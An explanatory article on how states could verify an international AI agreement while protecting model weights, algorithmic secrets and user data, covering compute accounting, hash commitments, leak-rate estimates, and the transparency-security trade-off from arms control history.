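# Protecting model weights and trade secrets during international AI verification

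## What an AI agreement would require states to check

International AI verification refers to the methods states could use to check whether other states are keeping to an agreement about artificial intelligence. The idea comes from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance directly. An AI agreement would require states to check computations, which happen inside data centres and leave little for a visitor to see. The surest way to learn what a computer did is to examine the model, the program and the data it worked on, but states and companies have strong reasons to keep these secret. Much of the research on AI verification is therefore about ways to check a computation without revealing them.

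As of early December 2026, no international agreement sets verified limits on AI development, though some have been proposed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still treats verification between the two countries as something to prepare for. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the understanding that the two countries' presidents reached in November 2026 concerns military decisions, not the building of models.

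Most of the field's vocabulary comes from three research agendas, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calls the field's major works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors could verify three example goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming test results. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computations after five years of serious effort, though not today. *Verifying International Agreements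 on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits the problem into four subgoals and describes six largely independent ways of meeting them, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes.

### Models, chips and data centres

A current AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights (or parameters). During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which a computer combines a user's question with the weights to calculate an answer. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and expertise, but anyone who copies the weights can run inference without doing the training.

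Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Baker and colleagues call AI development or deployment "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and note that by early 2025 the most advanced projects were already near hundreds of thousands. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report points out that most chips that can run a model can also train one. If a state says it uses its chips only for inference, somebody therefore has to check.

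Proposals focus on chips and the large buildings that house them for practical reasons. A training method may fit on a few pages, and stored data takes up little room. Electricity is easier to measure than either, but it has countless other uses. AI chips are bulky in the quantities that matter and do AI work far better than other hardware. They also come through a very narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits. Finished data centres and their power sources are visible from outside, which an article in War on the Rocks gives as a reason to monitor them. A threshold of thousands of chips also keeps inspectors away from universities' small clusters and home computers.

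Checking only large data centres could miss some dangerous models. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, so Scher and Thiergart warn that an agreement might have to cover fairly small data centres too. Any threshold for a "large data centre" is therefore provisional, and states would have to revise it as methods improve.

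### Prover and Verifier

Researchers borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the state or firm that tries to show it is complying with an agreement, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks the Prover's claims. A Prover may be trying to prove something false. In an agreement between two rivals, each state would be both Prover and Verifier. A third party could also act as Verifier, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

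The process starts with the Prover declaring which large collections of chips it owns and what it has run on them. A declared workload is a computation that the Prover has reported in this way, with claims about the model, code and data. Baker and colleagues would have these declarations contain the weights themselves, the training code, and the data from both training and use. Since declaring this material openly would give it away, they want technology that lets the Verifier test it without reading it.

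### A running case

Suppose two rival states agree that a model may be widely deployed only if it has passed tests they both accept. The tests might measure, for example, how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. One of the states, the Prover, runs a site with 200,000 AI chips that serves a secret one-trillion-parameter model to many users. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up one terabyte.

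A terabyte of model weights fits on a portable drive, but the site that runs the model is very hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten equate about 10,000 H100-class chips with 10 megawatts of power, so 200,000 of them would draw about 200 megawatts. The rival state knows where the building is, but it does not know which model runs inside, whether that is the model that passed the tests, or whether anything else runs there.

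The word "only" makes this rule demanding. The Prover has to reveal something about a particular model to show that it passed its tests, but to show that no untested model has been deployed, the Prover has to account for everything its chips did and for every large group of chips it owns. Verifying the rule therefore requires meeting all four subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out.

### The four subgoals

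**Declared computations are described truthfully (Subgoal 1A).** The obvious way to cheat in the running case is to submit a safe model for testing and serve a different one. An inspector with no privacy tool would ask for the weights, the serving software and a set of recorded requests with their answers, then run the requests through the model again to see whether the answers match, a check called re-execution. To check a declaration about training, the inspector would need the training data, the training code and copies of the weights saved during the run, so that they could repeat randomly chosen parts of it.

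A match is good evidence, but it can mislead. Repeated runs may reproduce a result only approximately, and Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover might be able to fabricate records of a computation that never took place, so the inspector needs further tests for forgeries. Someone must also be able to confirm the Prover's claims about non-AI work, for example that 20,000 of its chips spent March on weather simulation.

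**The declared models, data and code obey the rules (Subgoal 1B).** An accurate declaration can still describe a violation. The Prover might list a deployment that lacked the required approval, hoping that nobody notices, or declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. To check for this, the inspector would run the agreed tests on the weights, read the training data if the agreement restricts it, and examine any filters the Prover has put on the model's inputs and outputs.

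Baker and colleagues give several reasons why it is not enough for an inspector to open an account and question the model like any other user. The operator might recognise the tester from the questions or the internet address and send back specially prepared answers. The inspector would also miss deployments that are closed to the public. Some rules concern a model's training history, which questioning the model will not reliably reveal. For a trustworthy result, the inspector needs the model itself, on hardware that the Prover cannot secretly influence. Even then, the result depends on the quality of the test, and MIRI judges that as of 2026 AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

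**Known data centres do nothing undeclared (Subgoal 2A).** Even if the tested model runs at the site exactly as declared on most of the chips, the remaining chips might be serving an untested one. To rule this out, the Verifier has to do what researchers call compute accounting. It adds up the chip-hours that the declared workloads used, compares the total with what the site could have delivered, and checks whether the gap is large enough for a violation.

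The running case shows roughly how precise this accounting must be. Over a 30-day month, 200,000 chips supply 144 million chip-hours. If the records account for 95 per cent of them, 7.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 10,000 chips running continuously. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the terabyte model needs at least thirteen such chips, and 10,000 could run several hundred copies. Accounting that is 95 per cent complete could therefore miss a wide deployment of the kind the rule forbids. At 99 per cent, the remainder is still equivalent to 2,000 chips, close to the lower edge of what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

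An inspector would be looking for undeclared work, so examining the declared model closely would not be enough. Without privacy tools, the inspector would want nearly everything: the log of every job, the contents of the chips' memory, the traffic between machines, and the power readings to compare with them. This would include data from jobs that have no bearing on the agreement, such as those of private customers or an intelligence service that rents part of the site.

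**No large data centres are hidden (Subgoal 2B).** The other checks are worth little if the Prover has an undeclared second site. Much as in traditional arms control, inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They could also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their eventual destruction. Some of this work needs no travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the camera through the building. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips along their supply chain than rely on spotting secret buildings.

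At present, a state might well be able to hide a site of 5,000 chips, but a second site as large as the 200,000-chip one would be easy to spot. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures they use, has located facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. A determined search would locate more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

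This is the only subgoal the inspector can check without access to the secret model. Lists of chips and addresses are sensitive for other reasons, but nobody can use them to run a model.

The four subgoals depend on each other. A Prover who wants to cheat needs to evade only one check and will choose the one least likely to expose it, so Baker and colleagues treat the strength of the weakest check as the approximate strength of the whole arrangement. This is approximate because a Prover could also combine several small violations, such as some hidden chips and some unaccounted hours at a known site. A state cannot make up for weak checks on undeclared work by testing the declared model more thoroughly.

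### Fixing a record with a hash

Nearly every proposal for protecting secrets during these checks uses a hash function, a public recipe that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

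In the running example, the Prover could hash its terabyte of weights before the tests begin and give the Verifier the resulting 64 characters. This hash is a commitment, meaning that it ties the Prover to those weights without revealing them. If equipment that both sides trust later hashes the weights on the serving chips and gets the same 64 characters, the deployed model is the tested model. Changing even one of the trillion weights would produce a different hash.

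Short or predictable data needs an extra step, because anyone who suspects that the hidden word is "hello" can hash "hello" and compare the results. The usual remedy is to attach a long random number to the data before hashing and keep that number secret until it is time to open the record.

States could treat records of activity in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The Verifier receives the hashes, the Prover keeps the data, and the Verifier may later ask for a sample to be checked. But a hash can only show that a file has stayed the same, not whether the model inside is dangerous or the training data broke a rule. To find that out, somebody still has to run tests on the files themselves, on a machine that one or both sides control.

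## What states and firms want to hide

Whoever runs those tests comes close to other secrets besides the weights. The site in the running case also holds the developer's unpublished methods, its users' conversations, and signs of what the state uses AI for. A leak would hurt different people depending on which secret got out. The secrets range in size from a sentence to many disks of data, so a safeguard that works for one can be useless for another.

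### Five kinds of secret

The weights are the most valuable single file on the site. A thief can run the model or retrain it for other purposes. The developer loses exclusive use of an expensive product, and its state may face a rival with the same capability. The competitive value fades as newer models appear. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could build an equivalent model two years later with an eighth of the computation, so stealing the old one would save it much less. The danger of misuse lasts longer, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models come out.

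An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method for building, training or running models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned this method before it was published could have improved every model it trained afterwards, if it had the chips, data and engineers, though the method alone would not have given it a working model. The developer would have lost its lead over any competitor that learned the method, and its state might have lost a lead over other states.

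Some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon somebody else finds them or finds something better. Rediscovering a method can take little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of them. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a rival would also gain from learning which ideas had worked at full scale.

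Leaks of training and user data can harm people who have no part in the agreement. A user's medical question may stay sensitive for a lifetime, and leaking one record is enough to do damage. For the developer, the value lies more in the bulky collection as a whole and in the compact method of selecting and cleaning it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic secrets to include that method but not the raw data.

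User data also raises a problem before an inspection begins, because re-execution works only if the operator has stored past requests and answers, and some customers insist that it store nothing. Some customers of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now have a zero-retention arrangement. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests.

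States have more reason than firms to hide the size and layout of their computing capacity. A rival who knows how many chips a country has can estimate how quickly it could train a new model, and a plan of the power and cooling lines would help a saboteur. Firms also want to hide their expansion plans from competitors. A state that joins an agreement based on compute accounting cannot hide its total capacity, because the Verifier needs to know how much computing each site could have delivered. But it can still hide the details of the layout, which stay useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands. The wiring between chips may also give clues about how the developer splits a model across them, which is an algorithmic secret.

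Lastly, states want to hide what they use models for, above all military uses. A rival could learn something about these uses from a customer's name or a burst of activity on a particular night, without reading any requests. Such a secret may stop mattering when an operation ends, or it may need protection for decades if revealing it would expose a source. Firms have a similar but milder concern, for example about unannounced products.

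### How quickly each could leak

Engineers measure information in bits, each of which records the answer to one yes-or-no question. The weights in the running case are one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Suppose a piece of inspection equipment contains a hidden channel carrying one megabit (a million bits) per second, about enough for a low-quality video. Sending the weights through it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The other sizes below are assumed round numbers, chosen to show the range.

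| What leaks | Assumed size | Time at one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at the site | 18 bits | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A method explained in 200 characters | 1,600 bits | Less than two thousandths of a second |
| Training software of 50,000 lines | 16 million bits | 16 seconds |
| Weights of the one-trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion bits | 93 days |
| Training text of 60 terabytes | 480 trillion bits | 15 years |

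A thief could halve the 93 days by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, with some loss of quality, and could use several channels at once. Even so, the theft would take weeks of steady transmission, which gives the defender time to notice. The defender can also tighten the limit on hidden traffic to below about 25,000 bits per second, so that sending out the full weights would take more than ten years. But the limit would have to be less than one bit every two days to keep the 200-character method from leaking for ten years. No useful inspection could work under that limit, since even a pass-or-fail result is one bit.

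Inspectors can also carry secrets out in their memory, which a limit on network traffic does not prevent. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The Prover has to keep such ideas from anyone who might leak them. The main safeguard in the RAND report is therefore compartments, which divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the report's highest level of protection, researchers do no sensitive work from home, face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. A foreign inspector who could walk around the site and talk to them would undo much of this protection.

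Limits on outgoing data protect weights best where little needs to go out. They are less effective at a site that serves the public, because the limit must leave room for legitimate answers. If a million people at a time each receive 200 characters per second, those answers total 1.6 billion bits per second. A leak of one megabit per second would be less than a thousandth of that flow, and a thief who controlled the whole flow could remove a terabyte of weights in under an hour and a half. A machine that only runs tests and returns a few results can have a far lower limit.

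### What the result itself reveals

Inspection can reveal secrets in two ways. The first is incidental disclosure, where an inspector learns something on the way to a result, such as a method on somebody's screen or a customer's name in a log. Better tools can reduce this, perhaps to almost nothing. The second is disclosure by the answer, where the agreed result itself reveals a secret. No tool can remove this, because the Verifier is meant to receive the result, so only the choice of question can limit it.

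A test score is the simplest example. If a model scores highly on a test of weapons knowledge, the rival learns that the Prover has a model with that knowledge, even without seeing its weights. This does little harm when the model is on public sale, since the rival could have tested it anyway, but it may do great harm when the rival did not know that such a model existed.

Two results that each look harmless can also reveal more when combined. Suppose the Prover proves how much computation it used to train a model and separately reports the model's score. If a rival needed twice as much computation for the same score, it can infer from the halving rate above that its methods are about eight months behind. The rival still does not know what the Prover did differently, but it knows that more efficient methods exist and are worth looking for.

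A yes-or-no result reveals less than a number because the Verifier might learn only that a training run stayed below the agreed limit. But if the Verifier can keep asking with new limits, it can closely estimate the true figure. Each answer can halve the range in which the figure could lie, so twenty answers can narrow it to about a millionth of its original size. An agreement would have to set the number of questions as well as their form.

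Automated inspection can also reveal secrets. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a developer's code and report only findings relevant to compliance, such as that the code contains a new training algorithm of a prohibited kind. Inspectors would not read the code, but they would still learn that the developer has a new algorithm.

Developers also have reason to protect the text their models produce. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which gives it some of the other model's abilities without access to the weights. According to a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese firms did this to American models across millions of exchanges. Far fewer may be enough. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the company's threshold for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts.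 At 20,000 characters each, that would be 1.6 billion bits, one five-thousandth of the weights in the running case, and would take 27 minutes to pass through the one-megabit channel. When inspectors re-execute past requests, the Prover therefore has good reason to show them only whether the answers match.

### How secure the weights already are

How much the Prover could lose from an inspection depends partly on how secure its weights already were. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that defines five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, quotes the upper three. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the most capable states'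 top-priority operations. The essay puts the leading AI companies at about Level 3.

Newer reports are slightly less favourable. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that the companies are "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic disputes the reviews, objecting that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

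The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, are outside the scope of its present safeguards, and that no leading developer could stop them. This limitation matters most for an agreement between states. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

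Algorithmic secrets are probably no safer. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts how Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI in July through two employees' accounts and reached its internal code. Such break-ins are hard to rule out because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, a company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are also on laptops, in documents and in people's heads. They doubt that anyone could isolate those methods completely.

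Weights are still worth protecting from a state's inspectors even if that state could already steal them. A theft can fail or be discovered, and only a few states could attempt one, whereas careless inspection might give the weights to any government with an inspector on the team. Security may also improve before an agreement takes effect, making theft harder. It makes sense to judge an inspection by how much it adds to the existing risk of a leak. For today's weights, the added risk may be smaller than developers' public concern about theft would suggest.

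### Where firms and states disagree

In most agreements the Prover would be a state, while many of the secrets would belong to private firms. A firm wants to keep its secrets from all its competitors, including those in its own country. Its government may not mind if a good method spreads among domestic firms, but it does not want a rival state's military to get it. Firms also advertise test scores to win customers, while a defence ministry might prefer to keep them secret.

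States and firms also weigh the burden of security differently. Better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, which Rosen expects could slow the companies' work. The firm bears that burden, while a theft would also harm the public, so a firm may choose less security than its government would like. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should "be required to do a lot more".

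A government that helps protect a firm's secrets may also want to see or control them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* presents the theft of unreleased models as the main danger to American interests, and argues that companies cannot prevent it without government help. That help could give officials access to models and code that a firm has kept to itself. An international agreement could have the same effect if a national agency collected the firm's records before passing anything on to foreign inspectors. The firm would then want protection from its own government as well as from the inspectors.

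A firm may also need its government's permission to open its models to inspection. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) describes a June 2026 order in which the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in time, so it switched the models off worldwide and restored them on 1 July. Under such an order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign inspector query either model.

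The balance changes again for developers of open-weight models, who let anyone download the weights. China has embraced this approach, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Open-weight models can be capable. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu, to be in the same class at hacking as its own Mythos models, which Anthropic offers only to selected users.

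A state whose best models are open-weight loses nothing if an inspector copies them. The Verifier can download the weights and test them on its own machines without a privacy tool. The rule that only tested models may be widely deployed is harder to enforce, because once a developer has published its weights, other people can alter and run them. The state still has other secrets to protect, including its training methods, its users' data, its military work and any unreleased models.

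In an agreement between the United States and China, the United States would for now have more to lose from a leak of weights, because Chinese developers publish their best models. Tools that protect only weights would therefore help the United States more than China, whose developers would have more reason to worry about inspectors learning their methods than about leaked weights. That could change quickly if Chinese developers stopped publishing those models.

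## Why inspection that proves compliance can also weaken the inspected state

A state will refuse inspections that harm it more than the agreement helps it. The openness needed to show compliance can also make the inspected state less secure, a problem political scientists call the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the main account in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which asks why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons when both would save money by doing so. They find the usual answer, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They argue that states rarely do this because the inspectors would also learn how to defeat them.

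### Coe and Vaynman's model

The model has two states, the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover may be secretly building up its arms, and the Verifier wants to know whether it is. In each period the Verifier either offers to settle their disputes or takes a costly step, such as imposing sanctions, building up its own arms or going to war. If the Verifier makes an offer, the Prover decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm. Arming costs money and may take several attempts.

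If the Prover doesn't allow inspection, the Verifier has only its own spies and satellites, which have some chance of detecting an attempt to arm. Inspection raises that chance, but the Verifier may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

Some deals need no inspections because spying is good enough. The condition for such a deal is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is what the Prover expects to gain by cheating. Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, G is the advantage of having the new arms over being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is what the Prover expects to lose, where S is the value the agreement creates. The Prover loses S if it arms successfully and this becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the Verifier detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below one,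 discounts later gains and losses. The more the Prover could gain by cheating, the higher τ has to be.

When spying alone doesn't reveal enough to catch cheating, the deal needs inspections. Beyond a certain level of openness, however, the Verifier would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. A Prover that foresees this will not allow that much openness. An inspected deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to catch cheating is no greater than the most the Prover can safely allow.

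A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two limits can cross. Having no agreement is worth zero points to each state, and keeping the agreement is worth 20. Cheating is worth 50 points to the Prover if it goes undetected. If the Verifier detects it, the agreement ends and the Prover gets nothing. At a 60 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth an average of 20 points (40 per cent of 50), the same as complying. The minimum chance of detection is therefore 60 per cent.

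Suppose that inspections thorough enough to make detection certain would also give the Verifier information worth 25 points if it broke the agreement, and that lighter inspections would give it proportionally less. At 80 per cent detection, the information is worth 20 points, as much as the agreement itself, so any level between 60 and 80 per cent satisfies both states. At a more sensitive site, full access might be worth 50 points. The information would then be worth 20 points at only 40 per cent detection, which is below the 60 per cent minimum, so no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

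Dividing the gains differently would not help. If the Verifier gave one of its 20 points to the Prover, the minimum would fall to 58 per cent, but the maximum would also fall, to 38 per cent.

If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the upper limit would disappear. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states would then always reach a deal, and that the deal would not need perfect monitoring. The proof assumes that both sides save money by not arming, which fits missiles better than AI, since AI development also earns money. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge leaving out deals that restrict valuable civilian activity. They also assume that inspectors never raise false alarms, though a modest number would not change the result. AI inspections might raise more false alarms than that if re-execution often failed to match an accurate record.

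### The trade-off in past negotiations

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in stock. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

In Iraq after 1991, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites even though it had no banned weapons left, as investigators later established. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened.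 Recordings of Saddam's meetings provide good support for the claim about inspections, but the claim about the war is much harder to test.

The trade-off between verification and security became milder during the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed close inspection of a single production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The trade-off eased partly because equipment had improved and partly because Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

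The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore important, but this figure is not the share of failures it caused. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreements possible.

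### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum in the example above.

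Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When a technology has many uses, inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement, which lowers the maximum access a state can safely allow. Vaynman and Volpe applied both variables to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to checking limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on spying or on restricted inspections |
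| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements, none with effective verification |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used in the civilian economy and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A technology can move into this zone over time, as satellites did. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. By the 1980s many industries relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

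Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that an AI system's purpose may be visible only deep in its code, which states would not want to show because many of their other weapons and products would use the same methods. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

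Daley (2026) disputes this placement in *Proving the Negative*, putting large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology because they are easy to see but may do civilian and military work side by side. Vaynman and Volpe's data provide little evidence about such clusters, because the data exclude the means of producing weapons and components such as microprocessors. Their forecast for AI therefore applies less directly to agreements that rely on counting and checking chips.

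The wording of the rule also matters. In the running case, every widely deployed model must have passed the tests, whether its use is military or civilian. This avoids much of the distinguishability problem because the inspector does not have to work out what each model is for, although telling tested models from untested ones is still difficult. The rule does not solve the integration problem, since the inspector must still account for work done for every customer on the site.

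Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. He argues that if researchers could develop secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips, the remaining worries would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control, though developing such methods is a large condition. According to AMC Insights (2026), a comparison of arms control agreements, less intrusive measures are likely to be the most feasible for AI.

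### The failed biological weapons protocol

The closest precedent for a negotiation in the dead zone comes from biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal means of verification. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol under which they would declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them.

The United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol on 25 July 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), chief US negotiator Donald Mahley warned that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". For example, a visitor could learn a firm's market size from its production capacity, or see how it had arranged its equipment to work efficiently. The United States also had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant and did not want to expose it.

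Mahley also objected that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that no list of them would stay accurate. He opposed other countries' demands to give up existing export controls, and he doubted that the US Senate would approve the text. He also reported that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. In the example's terms, the United States doubted that any amount of access could reach the 60 per cent minimum, so better protection for secrets would not have answered that objection.

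Supporters of the protocol thought the secrecy argument was weak. Shortly before the rejection, Rosenberg noted in *Allergic Reaction* that other countries had reported twelve trial visits and concluded each time that confidential information could be protected. Many of the same facilities already came under the more intrusive Chemical Weapons Convention, and drug companies were used to inspections by regulators, including foreign ones. Mahley himself had told Congress in 2000 that he expected the effect on American facilities to be manageable. But the trials are weaker evidence that secrets would be safe from hostile inspectors, because most were reported by US allies and only half involved more than one country or foreign observers.

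The talks might have failed even without the American rejection. In *The BWC Protocol* (2004), Ward, a former deputy head of the US delegation, describes a Russian attempt to add definitions and permitted quantities that would have shielded illegal work. Developing countries wanted binding promises of aid, and Iran and China, among others, wanted a mainly Western group of suppliers to end its export controls. Russia and China also opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Ward had an obvious interest in defending his delegation, but he supports his account with the other delegations' written proposals. Secrecy was an obstacle to the protocol, but there is little reason to think that removing it would have been enough for the talks to succeed.

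### What privacy-preserving tools claim to do

An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, along with a way to confirm that the right code ran on the right data. The claim is that inspectors could then have the same chance of catching a violation while learning fewer secrets, or a better chance while learning no more.

In the example, a tool that halved the value of what inspectors learned at the sensitive site, from 50 points to 25, would make an impossible agreement workable at any level from 60 to 80 per cent. Harack and colleagues define an agreement as verifiable in theory if a perfect tool of this kind, one that fully preserved privacy, could check it, though the agreement may not be verifiable in practice.

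Even a perfect tool would not reduce the benefits of cheating. The Verifier would also still need reason to believe that the data it checked came from the real system and that no other system existed. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic difficulty that both sides have to be open to a deal before ways to enforce it matter.

### Can better verification make agreement harder?

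Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. His test case is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

Suppose the Prover regularly reports its total chip use. AI software that improves the Verifier's analysis of these totals may help it find an undeclared run. By combining the totals with satellite images, hiring records and publications, the Verifier may also learn how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable the country's computing supply is. The Prover therefore restricts what it shares, and has to allow for what future software might extract from stored records. With less data, the Verifier is less certain and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand a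 stricter standard of proof, which makes the Prover more worried about spying.

The numerical example shows when the first part of this argument holds. At the less sensitive site, where full access was worth 25 points, records that gave a 40 per cent chance of detection also gave the Verifier other information worth 10 points. New software might raise the chance of detection from the same records to 60 per cent but double the value of the other information to 20 points. The maximum safe level of detection would then fall from 80 to 60 per cent, and an agreement that had some room for error would have none. If the software instead doubled the chance of detection and raised the value of the other information by only half, the upper limit would disappear. Better analysis therefore harms an agreement only when it improves spying faster than detection. Daley does not show whether AI will improve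 spying or detection faster.

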